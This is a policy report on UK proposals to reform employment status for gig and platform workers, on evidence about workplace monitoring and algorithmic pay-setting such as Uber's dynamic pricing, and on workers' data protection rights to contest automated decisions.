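Suppose Priya, a freelance designer, redraws a restaurant chain's menus for £1,800. She works from home, sets her own prices and has six other clients. The chain hired her for her style and would not accept a substitute, so she provides the service personally, but the chain is her client. She also advertises to the public, keeps a client base and invoices clients directly, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft lists among the usual signs of self-employment.

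| | Marek, present test | Marek, proposed test | Priya, present test | Priya, proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract to do work for the company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal service, or control where the test allows it | No, because of the substitution clause | Yes, through control | Yes, she does the work herself | Yes, she does the work herself |
| Company is a client or customer | Tribunal need not decide | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
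| Who must prove status | Marek | The company | Priya | The chain |
| Likely result | Self-employed | Worker | Self-employed | Self-employed |

The new test would not change Priya's employment status. The only difference is that the chain would have to prove its case if she brought a claim, and her invoices and website would probably be enough to do that.

Her position would be less clear if the chain then engaged her four days a week for a year, gave her a desk and told her which jobs to do first. She might be a worker under either test, because she does the work herself and the chain looks less like a customer the longer the arrangement lasts. Who bears the burden of proof matters most to freelancers in this position and the companies that hire them.

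### Penalties, the Fair Work Agency and an online tool

Most people misclassified by a company never go to a tribunal, so the government also wants to give companies a reason to apply a ruling to staff who did not bring the case. It proposes to make repeated failure to recognise employment status an aggravating factor. A tribunal could then impose an additional penalty on a business that denied someone's status after an earlier ruling in favour of colleagues on broadly similar facts.

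The current maximum penalty of £20,000 is about what Marek's company would save on him alone in two years, so it would do little to deter a large company unless tribunals imposed it in many cases. Platforms could also dispute whether the facts were "broadly similar", since an app may have changed several times between the first ruling and the next claim.

Many couriers will not sue a company that they depend on for work. The government therefore asks whether the Fair Work Agency should use its powers to bring civil proceedings and provide legal assistance to settle people's employment status. A case brought by the Agency could test a company's whole model without one courier having to face its lawyers alone. Taylor chairs the Agency, so he might then enforce a version of his own recommendation.

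The government also suggests an interactive online assessment that would give people a non-binding indication of their status. The tax authority, HMRC, already runs a similar tool for tax, known as CEST, and its record gives reason for caution. In May 2026, HMRC lost a long case over £584,000 in tax when a tribunal ruled that football referees were self-employed. Young (2026), in *HMRC concedes defeat on referees as decade-long IR35 fight ends*, reports that HMRC will not appeal, and that Dave Chaplin, a specialist in tax status, thinks the case exposed flaws in the tool. A questionnaire on employment rights would have the same difficulty, because software can record that an app sets the route but cannot easily determine whether the resulting control is significant.

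### Protections for people who stay self-employed

Priya would gain something from the consultation's other proposals, which would give certain self-employed people a right to a written statement of the work, its expected duration, the payment and how either side can end the arrangement. The statement would not guarantee prompt payment, but she could use it as evidence if the chain denied what it had agreed.

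The government is also exploring wider protection against blacklisting, where businesses keep or share lists of people to avoid hiring. IPSE, which represents freelancers, says members who want to dispute their pay or complain of bullying can face this threat. A blacklisted freelancer who depends on a few clients in one industry can lose far more than a single contract.

UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026) records a November 2026 exchange in which the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked how employment status affects delivery riders' safety protection. The minister, Stephen Timms, replied that many riders are self-employed, so they have a legal duty not to put others at risk and are responsible for the safety of their own vehicles. He said companies should give them suitable information and instruction, but riders remain responsible for following it.

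His answer does not cover a self-employed rider who logs off because the roads are icy and then receives fewer orders. One of the October proposals would stop companies from penalising self-employed people for taking appropriate action in response to serious and imminent danger. Self-employed people could also gain wider access to the role of trade union safety representative. A rider would still have to show that the fall in orders was a penalty, which is hard to do without knowing how the software allocates orders.

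### Taylor's version and the European one

The control test is close to the one Taylor's panel recommended in 2017. But the panel wanted Parliament to set out the main criteria for every status in law, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *Employment status and the gig economy* notes, while the 2026 proposals focus on one requirement for worker status.

The government's summary of the 2026 proposals also does not mention mutuality of obligation, which is whether one side must keep offering work and the other must keep accepting it. In 2018, Theresa May's government considered giving less weight to both this and substitution, according to a response by IPSE. The omission matters for people who wait for jobs, such as the Bolt drivers who had no worker contract until they accepted a trip. Relaxing the personal service test would not obviously change their position.

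The government's proposal on the burden of proof goes further than Taylor's, because its presumption would apply without the online result and Acas certificate that his panel wanted claimants to obtain first.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which does not bind Britain, also contains a presumption. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write its provisions into national law. Apart from its rules on algorithms, its main effect is that the law presumes an employment relationship between a platform and a person who works through it when facts indicate direction and control. The platform can rebut this by proving that no such relationship exists under national law.

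| | Taylor Review, 2017 | UK proposals, 2026 | EU directive, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | All sectors | All sectors | Platform work only |
| Status at stake | Dependent contractor, a renamed worker | Worker | Employment relationship, as each country defines it |
| What triggers the presumption | A favourable result from an online tool and an Acas certificate | A tribunal claim | Facts indicating direction and control |
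| Where it applies | Tribunals | Tribunals | Courts and administrative proceedings |
| Tax | Wanted tax and employment status to align | Unaffected | Outside the presumption unless a country extends it |

An EU courier in Marek's position could therefore end up with more protection than Marek would, because in most member states the presumed status carries an employee's full protection, including against unfair dismissal. But the courier must first establish facts that point to control, which a British claimant would not have to do. Unlike the British presumption, the EU rule would not cover a self-employed shop assistant or hotel cleaner who found the work without a platform.

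The directive may also work very differently from country to country. The European Commission proposed a common list of criteria, but governments dropped it during negotiations and left the meaning of direction and control to national law and EU case law. Britain would similarly leave the meaning of "significant" to its tribunals, but those tribunals are all bound by the same higher courts.

### Who would gain, and what people think of the plan

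Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, announced the plan at Labour's conference on 28 September 2026. He said it would give up to 100,000 more people the national living wage and holiday pay (Jones, 2026, *Reynolds vows to close bogus self-employment loophole*). That is about 0.3 per cent of people in work. The TUC counts 4 million people in insecure work, but many of them already have worker status and would need a single status to gain more.

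Unions have still welcomed the plan. The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal staff, took a motion to abolish bogus self-employment to the conference, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *Government Announcement on Ending Bogus Self-Employment* (2026). The union's leaders called the consultation a "significant win" in a letter included in the branch's *Ending Bogus Self-Employment* (2026). They argue that Royal Mail, which employs its staff directly, has to compete with parcel companies that avoid employer's national insurance, sick pay and holiday pay.

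The union is right that competition is uneven. Its most striking figure is that Royal Mail pays about £600 million a year in employer's national insurance while most of its competitors pay nothing. The proposals would narrow the gap in costs by making rivals pay the minimum wage and holiday pay to couriers who became workers. They would not change the difference in national insurance, which depends on tax and social security rules that the consultation leaves alone.

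Before the consultation, the TUC argued that millions would miss out on the Employment Rights Act's new rights unless ministers reformed employment status. One of its examples is Temper, a platform that recruits people as self-employed contractors one shift at a time. If those people were workers, they would gain the Act's rights to notice and cancellation pay, which are most useful to people who find work by the shift. The example also shows why a control test should not be limited to drivers and riders.

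Freelancers' organisations have worried about the opposite error. IPSE wanted the consultation to ensure that genuine freelancers are not "caught in the crossfire", and argued that they need a simpler way to prove they are in business. The employers' group the CBI had earlier asked for a "green card" under IR35, the tax rules for people who work through their own companies. A non-binding online indication would give clients much less assurance than a card they could rely on, and the presumption might make a nervous client less willing to hire a freelancer for a long project. That risk seems small for someone like Priya and more serious for a contractor with one client.

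Businesses are divided over the reform. Reynolds said that companies as well as workers kept raising the issue with him, and firms that hire their own drivers have an interest in it. At the same conference, the British Chambers of Commerce complained about the rising cost of employment but did not address this proposal. Platforms have the most to lose. In its appeal, Bolt relies partly on its drivers' freedom to pass rides to other drivers, an argument that would carry much less weight under the new test.

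In the April debate, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked ministers to go further, with a timetable for legislation, better pensions for people in the gig economy and a higher minimum wage on zero-hours contracts at times of normal demand, according to Parallel Parliament. The Conservatives refused to legislate on status when they were last in government. Deloitte reports that respondents to the consultation at that time feared a test fixed in law would not be flexible enough for new business models. A test based on "significant" control is less rigid, but it does not give the certainty that many of the same respondents wanted.

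Labour faces internal pressure to move faster. The day before the consultation opened, Belger (2026) warned in *Labour must keep its pledges to the self-employed* that the party would lose votes if it did not. The CWU expects legislation in the next King's Speech, but the law firm Osborne Clarke says the timing is unconfirmed. The firm is already advising companies that use contractors to check whether the contractors' substitution rights reflect what happens in practice, and to keep clear evidence for each status decision.

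## What does the evidence show about monitoring and algorithmic control of workers?

The most detailed British evidence on algorithmic control concerns pay. Records that 258 Uber drivers obtained from the company show that average hourly earnings fell after it changed its pricing algorithm in 2023, but they do not prove that the algorithm caused the fall. The evidence on monitoring in general is weaker. Survey estimates of how many employers monitor workers differ, a large European study found only a weak link between monitoring and ill health, and many claims about its benefits are based on managers' beliefs.

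### How many employers monitor their staff

In its 2026 consultation on workplace monitoring, the UK government said recent estimates of its prevalence ranged from 20 to 85 per cent. Five polls show how such a wide range can arise. The ICO (2023) commissioned a poll of the general public. Management-Issues' *UK workplace surveillance study* (2025) reports a Chartered Management Institute (CMI) poll of managers. ExpressVPN's *UK survey* of employers and employees provides two figures. The research company Britain Thinks polled workers for the TUC, which repeats the result in *A snapshot of workers in Wales' understanding and experience of AI*. TechRadar's *Half of workers worry AI will still take their job* (2026) describes the most recent poll, a survey linked to the GMB union.

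| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,012 UK adults, 2023 | A current or former employer had monitored them | 19% |
| Over 900 managers, 2025 | Their organisation monitors online activity | 30% for remote staff, 32% for hybrid teams, 36% for on-site staff |
| ExpressVPN's employees | They suspect that their employer tracks their hours, productivity or location | 45% |
| Workers in the GMB-linked survey, 2026 | Their employer uses AI to monitor or track them | 48% |
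| Workers polled for the TUC | Some form of surveillance in their current or most recent job | 60% |
| ExpressVPN's employers | They use some form of online monitoring | 85% |

The ICO's figure is low partly because the poll covered all adults, including some who had retired and some who may never have had an employer. The figure also depends on what people think of as monitoring. The pollsters offered nine examples, and 40 per cent of those who believed an employer had monitored them chose timekeeping. That is under 8 per cent of all adults, yet far more people must have used a clocking-in machine or a staff pass. Many of them probably saw it as an ordinary part of going to work.

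Managers know more than their staff about what their employer tracks, but they do not know everything. The technology news site ITPro reports that in the CMI poll, the number of managers who did not know what tracking their employer did was nearly as high as the number who said it monitored people. The share of managers whose employers monitor people could therefore be higher than the poll found.

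The government's highest figure for the share of employers that monitor staff online, 85 per cent, comes from an ExpressVPN survey of 1,000 employers, which the government cites through TechRadar's *85% of UK employers admit to spying on their employees*. The figure counts any employer that uses any online monitoring tool. Only 27 per cent watched screens in real time, and 36 per cent tracked which websites staff visited. ExpressVPN sells software that hides internet traffic, and its report on the survey recommends the product to worried employees.

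The share of managers or workers who report monitoring in a poll can also differ from the share of employers that use it. If a firm with 1,000 staff monitors all of them and nine firms with 10 staff each monitor nobody, one employer in ten uses monitoring but 92 per cent of workers are monitored. A poll of managers would probably give a figure closer to 92 per cent, since large firms have more managers.

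The UK government relied on two different polls when it argued that monitoring is spreading. It wrote that one in three organisations now monitor digital activity, a figure from the CMI, up from one in five employers in the ICO's research. The ICO polled members of the public, while the CMI polled managers about a narrower set of practices. Monitoring may well have grown, but comparing these polls cannot show it. In *Watching me, watching you*, the left-leaning think tank IPPR had already complained of "prominent data gaps" about who is affected.

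### Uber drivers' pay after dynamic pricing

Until 2023, Uber calculated UK fares from the distance and duration of a trip and kept a fixed share, at first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. It announced dynamic pricing in London in February 2023 and had extended it to the whole country by that summer. An algorithm now sets the passenger's price and the driver's fee separately for each trip, using factors such as the location, the time and the chance of a cancellation. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and banned them from asking.

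Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, got round this by using drivers' own data. Data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit run by James Farrar, one of the two test claimants in the Uber case, requests these copies for drivers. The researchers, computer scientists at the University of Oxford, analysed 258 drivers' records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber's files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time. A group of 15 drivers helped them choose what to measure.

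| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay for all the time a driver was available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay for time on a job, including the drive to the pick-up | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's cut of the fare, mean across trips | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour on a job, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, compare the year before the change with the year after, and exclude drivers' costs such as fuel and insurance. The first row uses the employment tribunal's definition of working time, which the Supreme Court upheld, and the second uses Uber's.

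Uber drivers' hourly pay fell by 3 per cent for time on a job and by 14 per cent for all available time. The ratio of these two rates suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60 per cent of their available time before the change and 53 per cent after it, so most of the fall in hourly pay came from extra waiting. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for their next job than carrying passengers. Uber does not pay for that time, so it can admit more drivers at little cost.

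The mean and median of Uber's cut differ because Uber sometimes paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, which pulls the mean down. The mean also understates Uber's share of total fares, because Uber took larger percentages of higher fares. For example, if Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, the mean cut is 25 per cent, but Uber keeps £17 of the £50, which is 34 per cent. Drivers earned less per minute on trips for which passengers paid more.

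Dynamic pricing also made drivers' past experience less useful. Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as its length and the day of the week. They scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 data scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 data scored minus 54 for 2023. One trained on 2023 data scored 0.89 for 2024. Pay was therefore still predictable under the new system, at least for a model with far more data than any driver has, but drivers had to learn the new patterns from scratch.

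The researchers could follow 114 drivers through both years. Hourly pay fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, and the average fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper calls this a larger fall than the one across all drivers, but it is £1.45, less than half the £3.14 fall across all drivers. This is possibly because the researchers adjusted only the £3.14 figure for inflation. The drivers who did better tended to accept slightly more of the trips they were offered.

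### What the Uber records cannot show

The study compares the same company before and after a change, with no group of drivers who stayed on the old system. Binns and colleagues say they therefore cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. Passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed. Drivers in the group of 15 mentioned 10,000 new drivers on the road, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pricing system. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) goes further than the paper by stating that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

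Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip because the new system sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately, rather than fixing the commission.

The sample is also small, at 258 of roughly 100,000 drivers in the UK, and may not be typical, since people who ask a campaigning organisation for help with their data may have had more problems with Uber than others. Because of a change in Uber's files, the researchers had no figures on its cut for the year before dynamic pricing. Their baseline for what Uber kept per hour was instead January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the pandemic lockdowns. The records cover only work for Uber, so they do not show what drivers earned from other apps they had open at the same time.

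Uber told the trade publication TaxiPoint that it did not recognise the figures (*Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). It said UK drivers had taken home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and received a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber had earned. The study supports Uber on one point, since the mean cut stayed at 25 per cent. But total earnings do not refute a claim about hourly pay. Shared among 100,000 drivers, £1 billion over the quarter is about £770 a week each, which would be £19 an hour for a driver available for 40 hours a week and £13 for one available for 60.

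Worker Info Exchange made its own, larger claim that UK drivers lost $1.6 billion in the year to March 2025. It calculated this from a rise in Uber's worldwide commission, not from the 258 drivers' records, so the figure deserves much less weight.

### Shift apps

For apps that offer shifts in shops, cafés and hotels, the evidence consists mainly of the apps' advertised terms. *Behind the app*, Wieltschnig's report for the TUC, examined job adverts on Temper, which treats the people it supplies as self-employed. A café in London's royal parks offered £12.50 an hour for a barista with at least a year's experience. Temper charged 2.9 per cent for immediate payment, which reduced the rate to £12.14, below the minimum wage of £12.21. Workers who did not pay the fee had to wait 14 to 30 days for their money.

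Client companies choose the cancellation terms. A 6.5-hour shift at the café was worth £81.25. Under the café's terms, the barista would get nothing if it cancelled 25 hours ahead. If it cancelled 23 hours ahead, the barista could claim half, £40.63, but only within seven days. Clients can also use an option to move a shift's start or end by up to three hours.

The apps also give companies a means of control. Urban Outfitters, a clothes chain, told applicants that if they did well it might add them to a "Favourite Pool" and invite them back more often. Wieltschnig argues that people who must apply for every shift will not complain if they fear a bad review or no more invitations. One worker described that fear after using YoungOnes, a similar app that stopped operating in Britain in September 2025.

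Anybody can check the terms of an advert, so these adverts are good evidence of what companies can do. They are poor evidence of how often companies do it, because Wieltschnig chose the examples and the TUC is campaigning for a change in the law. The adverts do not show how many shifts clients cancel or what most people on Temper earn. They do show how hard it would be to bargain over pay, as one shop job had at least 149 applicants.

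### Warehouses, shops and deliveries

Bowdler, Lahti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic management and psychosocial risks at work* that these systems have spread quickly from platform work to logistics, retail and healthcare. Much of the evidence from British workers in these industries is testimony. A Morrisons shop worker told Organise, a campaign network for workers, that a new AI system "watches how long we take to do everything at work". The worker called it flawed and expected even loyal colleagues to leave. Someone at a large factory in Wales told the TUC that automated personnel systems gave people "no benefit of the doubt, no grey area".

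The CWU (2026) told the government that monitoring damages its members' physical and mental health, increases sickness absence and makes people more likely to leave. It drew on examples from postal, telecoms, technology and financial firms. If the union is right about absence and turnover, employers should see both in their personnel records. The CWU negotiates with these employers over monitoring, so its claims need checking against those records.

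This kind of testimony is useful for showing how a system can go wrong. For example, a scanner may record that a picker took four minutes over an item but not that the shelf was empty, which the picker knows. Testimony cannot show how common such errors are, and workers with a grievance are more likely to come forward.

### Stress and health

The largest recent study, *The association between core functions of algorithmic management and work-related health problems* (Müller, Danailova and colleagues, 2026), covers 27,242 workers in the European Union, Norway and Iceland, but not the UK. Interviewers telephoned the workers in April and May 2022 and asked whether their employer used digital devices to monitor people, to allocate tasks or shifts automatically, or to have others rate their performance. They also asked whether work had caused or worsened any of five health problems in the past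 year.

Each additional function that people reported was associated with 6 to 11 per cent higher odds of reporting a health problem, after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, contract, country, industry and five sources of stress at work. In the whole sample, 36 per cent reported headaches or eyestrain. For someone at that average risk, one more function would go with a risk of about 38 per cent, and all three with about 43 per cent.

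Older sources of stress, such as overwork, bullying or lack of autonomy, mattered far more than algorithmic management. Each additional one raised the odds of a health problem by 44 to 85 per cent. Of the three algorithmic management functions, only monitoring was linked to all five health problems.

These are correlations between people's own answers at a single point in time. Employers may monitor jobs that were already stressful, such as call-centre work, and someone who feels exhausted may be more aware of being watched. The results could also understate the harm. If software harms people by taking away their autonomy, then the researchers removed part of that harm by controlling for autonomy. The questions were also broad enough to count a customer's star rating on a tablet as algorithmic management.

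An older British study, funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, found something similar. According to *Great Britain*, a news item about the research, employees whose work was checked by computer systems had 7.5 per cent more work strain than people in similar jobs under traditional supervision. Comparing similar jobs partly addresses the possibility that stressful work attracts more monitoring, but the result is still a correlation.

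In ExpressVPN's survey, 46 per cent of employees said the thought of a boss watching their online activity caused them stress or anxiety, but this does not measure how monitoring affects people who experience it. The ICO's poll gives a better idea of what bothers people. Seventy per cent of adults said they would find monitoring intrusive, but the share was 47 per cent for timekeeping and 83 per cent for monitoring of personal devices. Fifty-seven per cent would feel uncomfortable taking a new job with an employer they knew would monitor them.

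### Autonomy

British workers' task discretion, meaning their ability to make decisions about their immediate work, has declined since 2012, according to *What is Happening to Participation at Work?* by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues. The finding comes from the Skills and Employment Survey, which academics have repeated since 1986. The 2024 round covered 4,893 workers, some interviewed face to face and others online, according to *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*.

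Losing control over work matters because people with more autonomy and control over their tasks tend to have higher job satisfaction and wellbeing, according to Understanding Society's *Growth with Purpose* (2026), which summarises evidence from a survey that follows the same households over time. *Growth with Purpose* also reports that zero-hours contracts significantly worsen mental health. When a warehouse picker has a zero-hours contract and a scanner that sets the pace, it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the scanner.

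Software is an obvious possible cause of the decline in discretion, but the decline alone does not show whether software or bad management is responsible. Taylor's panel found a similar trend in routine jobs in 2017 and blamed bad management, though software was an obvious possible cause then too. Managers can tighten control without software, and some software lets workers decide how to reach a target.

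### Safety and discrimination

The European evidence on accidents is mixed. Across the whole sample, the odds of an accident or injury rose by 7 per cent with each additional function. When Müller and colleagues let this link vary between countries, it was significant only in Greece and Sweden. They suggest that national safety rules may explain the difference. These results don't show which pattern Britain would follow.

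The Skills and Employment Survey shows no general decline in safety at work. The share of men who said their job put their health or safety at risk fell from 38 per cent in 2001 to 21 per cent in 2024, while the figure for women stayed at about 22 per cent, according to *Who's thriving, who's struggling and who's stuck at the kitchen table* from WISERD, a Welsh social research institute. These national figures would not reveal a rising injury rate in one industry, such as parcel delivery, or an improvement that came from better safety technology.

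Research on discrimination has focused more on who is likely to be monitored than on whether the software treats people unequally. According to IPPR's *Black employees are at highest risk of being targeted by worker surveillance* (2025), Black workers may face more surveillance because they are more likely than other ethnic groups to be in jobs with little autonomy (26 per cent) or low skill levels (42 per cent). IPPR treated these features, along with not belonging to a union, as signs of risk, but did not measure how much monitoring Black workers experience.

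The headline is therefore stronger than the evidence. One of the three signs points the other way, since Black employees are more likely to have union representation, according to The Independent's *The employees at highest risk of workplace surveillance revealed*. IPPR also named shop staff, warehouse workers, delivery drivers and call centre workers as being at high risk. That is plausible, but a survey that asked workers directly about monitoring, with results broken down by ethnicity and occupation, would be much better evidence.

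Software can also discriminate in how it uses the data. A system that ranks warehouse staff by speed may put a disabled worker at the bottom every week. The UK government recognises this danger, and British law already gives people ways to contest such results. The Uber study included too few women to show whether dynamic pricing affects men and women differently. They made up only 4 per cent of the sample, or about ten drivers.

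### Evidence that monitoring helps

The UK government believes that monitoring can improve safety, consistency, training and efficiency. Its consultation gives examples, such as spotting hazardous conditions, and asks respondents for evidence. In the CMI poll, 56 per cent of managers who support monitoring online activity said it helps to prevent misuse of systems, 55 per cent said it protects sensitive data and 42 per cent said it helps with compliance. Only 28 per cent thought it supported fairness, and 27 per cent thought it helped to manage performance and workload.

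Managers were divided on monitoring, with 53 per cent in favour of it on employers' devices and 42 per cent against. Of the opponents, 79 per cent said it undermines trust. Even supporters valued it mainly for security. That benefit is plausible, because a record can show who opened a confidential file when there is no other way to find out, but it does not justify measuring how fast people type.

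In ExpressVPN's survey, 91 per cent of employers thought online monitoring was an effective way to track performance, and 70 per cent claimed that it improved trust, morale and productivity. These are the opinions of employers who had already chosen to pay for the tools. Among their staff, however, 24 per cent felt more pressure to be active online than to do productive work, 18 per cent kept unneeded applications open to look busy, and 11 per cent used a mouse jiggler, a device that makes an idle computer seem in use.

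These answers suggest that monitoring can make its own measurements unreliable. If an employer counts active hours and staff respond by leaving programs open, recorded hours rise while output stays the same. The employer may then conclude that monitoring has raised productivity. HR Magazine's *Worker surveillance disproportionately affects low-skilled jobs* reports that Zofia Bajorek of the Institute for Employment Studies, a research organisation, warned that monitoring meant to raise productivity risks being counterproductive. Her warning was an expert opinion, not an experimental finding.

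An employer could test the effects of monitoring fairly cheaply. A delivery company planning to put cameras in its vans could first install them at half of its depots, chosen at random, and compare crashes, sickness and resignations in both halves for a year. It would have to count crashes from insurance claims or police reports, because the cameras would record near misses that previously went unnoticed. If the cameras worked, the other depots could get them later.

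Workers can also benefit from the data companies collect about them. Uber collected its drivers' data to run its business, and the drivers used the same data to work out their real hourly pay and the company's cut. They needed a legal right, a non-profit organisation and a team of computer scientists to do it.

Good use of monitoring data also depends on the manager who reads it. In the CMI article *Monitoring your teams* (Waller, 2025), the chief people officer of the financial services company Equiniti recalls finding that somebody was watching four hours of Netflix a night on the company's network. He decided that this was fine because the person was working away from home at the company's request. His management team was less tolerant of somebody who watched a test match during an important training session.

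## What can workers now find out and contest about automated decisions?

The Uber drivers who worked out their hourly pay used their right to obtain the personal data that a company holds about them. Data protection law gives everyone this right, whatever their employment status, and also lets them challenge a significant decision that software made without meaningful human involvement. Employment law protects people more strongly against unfair treatment, but mostly those with a qualifying employment status. Neither gives a workforce a reliable way to see how a system treats all its members.

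### An account closed for fraud

Suppose Samir, a private hire driver, gets all his work through one app. He learns through the app that the company has closed his account for fraud. Software had flagged several trips where he drove further than the suggested route. Samir says roadworks forced him to take detours.

The company should already have told its drivers what data it collects and why, normally in a privacy notice. If software alone makes significant decisions about them, the company must also tell them so and give meaningful information about the logic involved. But because one notice covers every driver, Samir might learn from it that the company checks routes for fraud, but not what counted against him.

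Samir can make a free subject access request to find that out. The company should send him his trip and location records, ratings, complaints and any fraud score or label it has given him. It can withhold some material, for example if releasing it would hamper the detection of crime. It has a month to reply, or three if the request is complex. If Samir normally works 40 hours a week at the minimum wage, he loses about £2,200 in a month without the app and about £6,600 in three months. The company does not have to reopen his account or pay him while he waits.

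The company must also write a data protection impact assessment if its monitoring is high risk, which according to the UK government includes profiling and continuous monitoring. The assessment should cover how likely the software is to accuse honest drivers and what the company does about it, so it could be the most useful document for Samir. However, the company has no general duty to publish it or give him a copy, and it must seek drivers' views on it only "where appropriate".

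If software alone closed the account, Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires the company to give Samir information about the decision, let him put his side, provide human intervention if he asks for it, and let him contest the outcome. If it refuses, he can complain to the ICO or sue in the civil courts, but not in an employment tribunal. The civil courts can order the company to comply and award compensation.

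### What the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed

The former Article 22 gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company could make such decisions only if they were necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorised them, or if the person had explicitly consented.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The ICO describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The lawyer Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Samir would therefore rely on the old Article 22 if the company closed his account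 in January 2026, and on the new rules if it did so in March.

Under the old law, Samir could have argued that the company had no right to let software close accounts. Now the company can usually rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud, if it offers the safeguards. Samir can still contest the result, but he is much less likely to stop the practice.

Parliament has pre-approved some purposes, including crime prevention, as "recognised" legitimate interests, which companies can rely on without weighing them against people's rights. They cannot do this for solely automated decisions with significant effects, so a company would have to weigh its interest in catching fraud against the effect on drivers like Samir.

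The other restriction concerns special category data, such as health records and biometric data used to identify a person by their face. Software alone may use such data to make a significant decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. An app that closed Samir's account because his selfie did not match would face tighter rules than one that closed it because he took detours.

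### When a human review counts

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains how the ICO interprets the new articles on automated decision-making (ADM). In its view, an automated result counts as a decision only if the system evaluates personal information, so a system that merely applies a simple rule set by a human may not be making one. Software that infers from a driver's routes that he is cheating passengers is clearly evaluating him. But an employer could argue that a clocking-in system that docks pay for lateness only applies a rule. If that argument succeeded, some of the crudest systems would fall outside the safeguards.

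The ICO gives an automatic freeze on a bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant, which is similar to Samir's case. It also applies the rules to an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay for each shift based on predicted productivity. Fares that vary from trip to trip could raise the same issue, although each fare has a smaller effect.

For human involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer to meet five criteria for every decision:

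- review it at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system and its limits
- take account of the relevant data

The company should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Designing the software does not count as review. Spot-checking does not count either, because some cases would go unchecked. The table applies the draft guidance to Samir's case.

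| What the company does | Does software alone decide? | Can Samir use the Article 22C safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Software closes the account and nobody looks at the case | Yes | Yes |
| Software closes accounts and staff check one in twenty | Yes | Yes |
| Software suspends Samir at once, and an investigator studies the evidence a week later before deciding whether to close the account | Yes for the suspension, probably not for the closure | Only against the suspension, if it is significant |
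| A trained investigator who can clear Samir studies the evidence before the company acts | No | No |

If an investigator reviews the evidence properly but never speaks to Samir, Article 22C does not entitle Samir to put his side, because a human made the decision. He might also lose the right to an explanation of the software's logic. Metikoš (2023), a legal researcher, noted that academics disagreed about whether the EU version of that right covers every form of automated decision-making or only solely automated decisions. A careful review before the decision may well be fairer to Samir than an appeal afterwards, but Samir has less power to check the decision.

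The guidance is also unfinished. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and in November its online advertising report, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will feed into a statutory code of practice. Courts can interpret the articles differently from the ICO.

### Rights that depend on status

Data protection law only partly covers whether the company treated Samir fairly. Other laws also cover this, but most of them are harder for him to use.

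| Law | Who can use it | What it offers after an account closure |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Anyone whose data the company holds | Data, information about the decision and, if software decided alone, a human review |
| Equality Act 2010 | Employees, workers and some self-employed people who contract to do the work personally | Compensation for discrimination |
| Unfair dismissal | Employees with two years' service, soon six months | Compensation or, rarely, the job back |
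| Health and safety | Companies must protect employees and others whom their work puts at risk; the main consultation duties cover employees | Little, unless the closure punished a safety complaint |
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Anyone, but directly only against public bodies | Nothing directly against a private platform |

An employee in Samir's position would have the strongest case. To dismiss an employee fairly for fraud, an employer needs a genuine belief in their guilt, based on a reasonable investigation, and should normally put the accusation to them first. A manager who relied on a software flag without asking about the roadworks would probably fail that test, even if the manager read the file and made the decision personally. If Samir is a worker rather than an employee, he cannot claim unfair dismissal.

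The Equality Act could help a worker if a company's software treats some groups worse than others. In an indirect discrimination claim, he would have to show that a practice put, for example, people who share his ethnicity at a particular disadvantage, and the company could then try to justify it. His own file would not show how the practice affected other people. A genuine right to send a substitute could also defeat the claim.

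Health and safety law is more useful for challenging an automated system that makes work dangerous than one that ends someone's work. If delivery targets encourage drivers to speed, the company should assess that risk even for people it does not employ. Inspectors are mainly responsible for enforcement.

The Human Rights Act gives public sector staff a direct claim to respect for their private life. Private sector staff benefit indirectly, because courts must interpret other laws compatibly with human rights as far as they can. In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages. The Court expects national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

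### The Uber and Ola rulings

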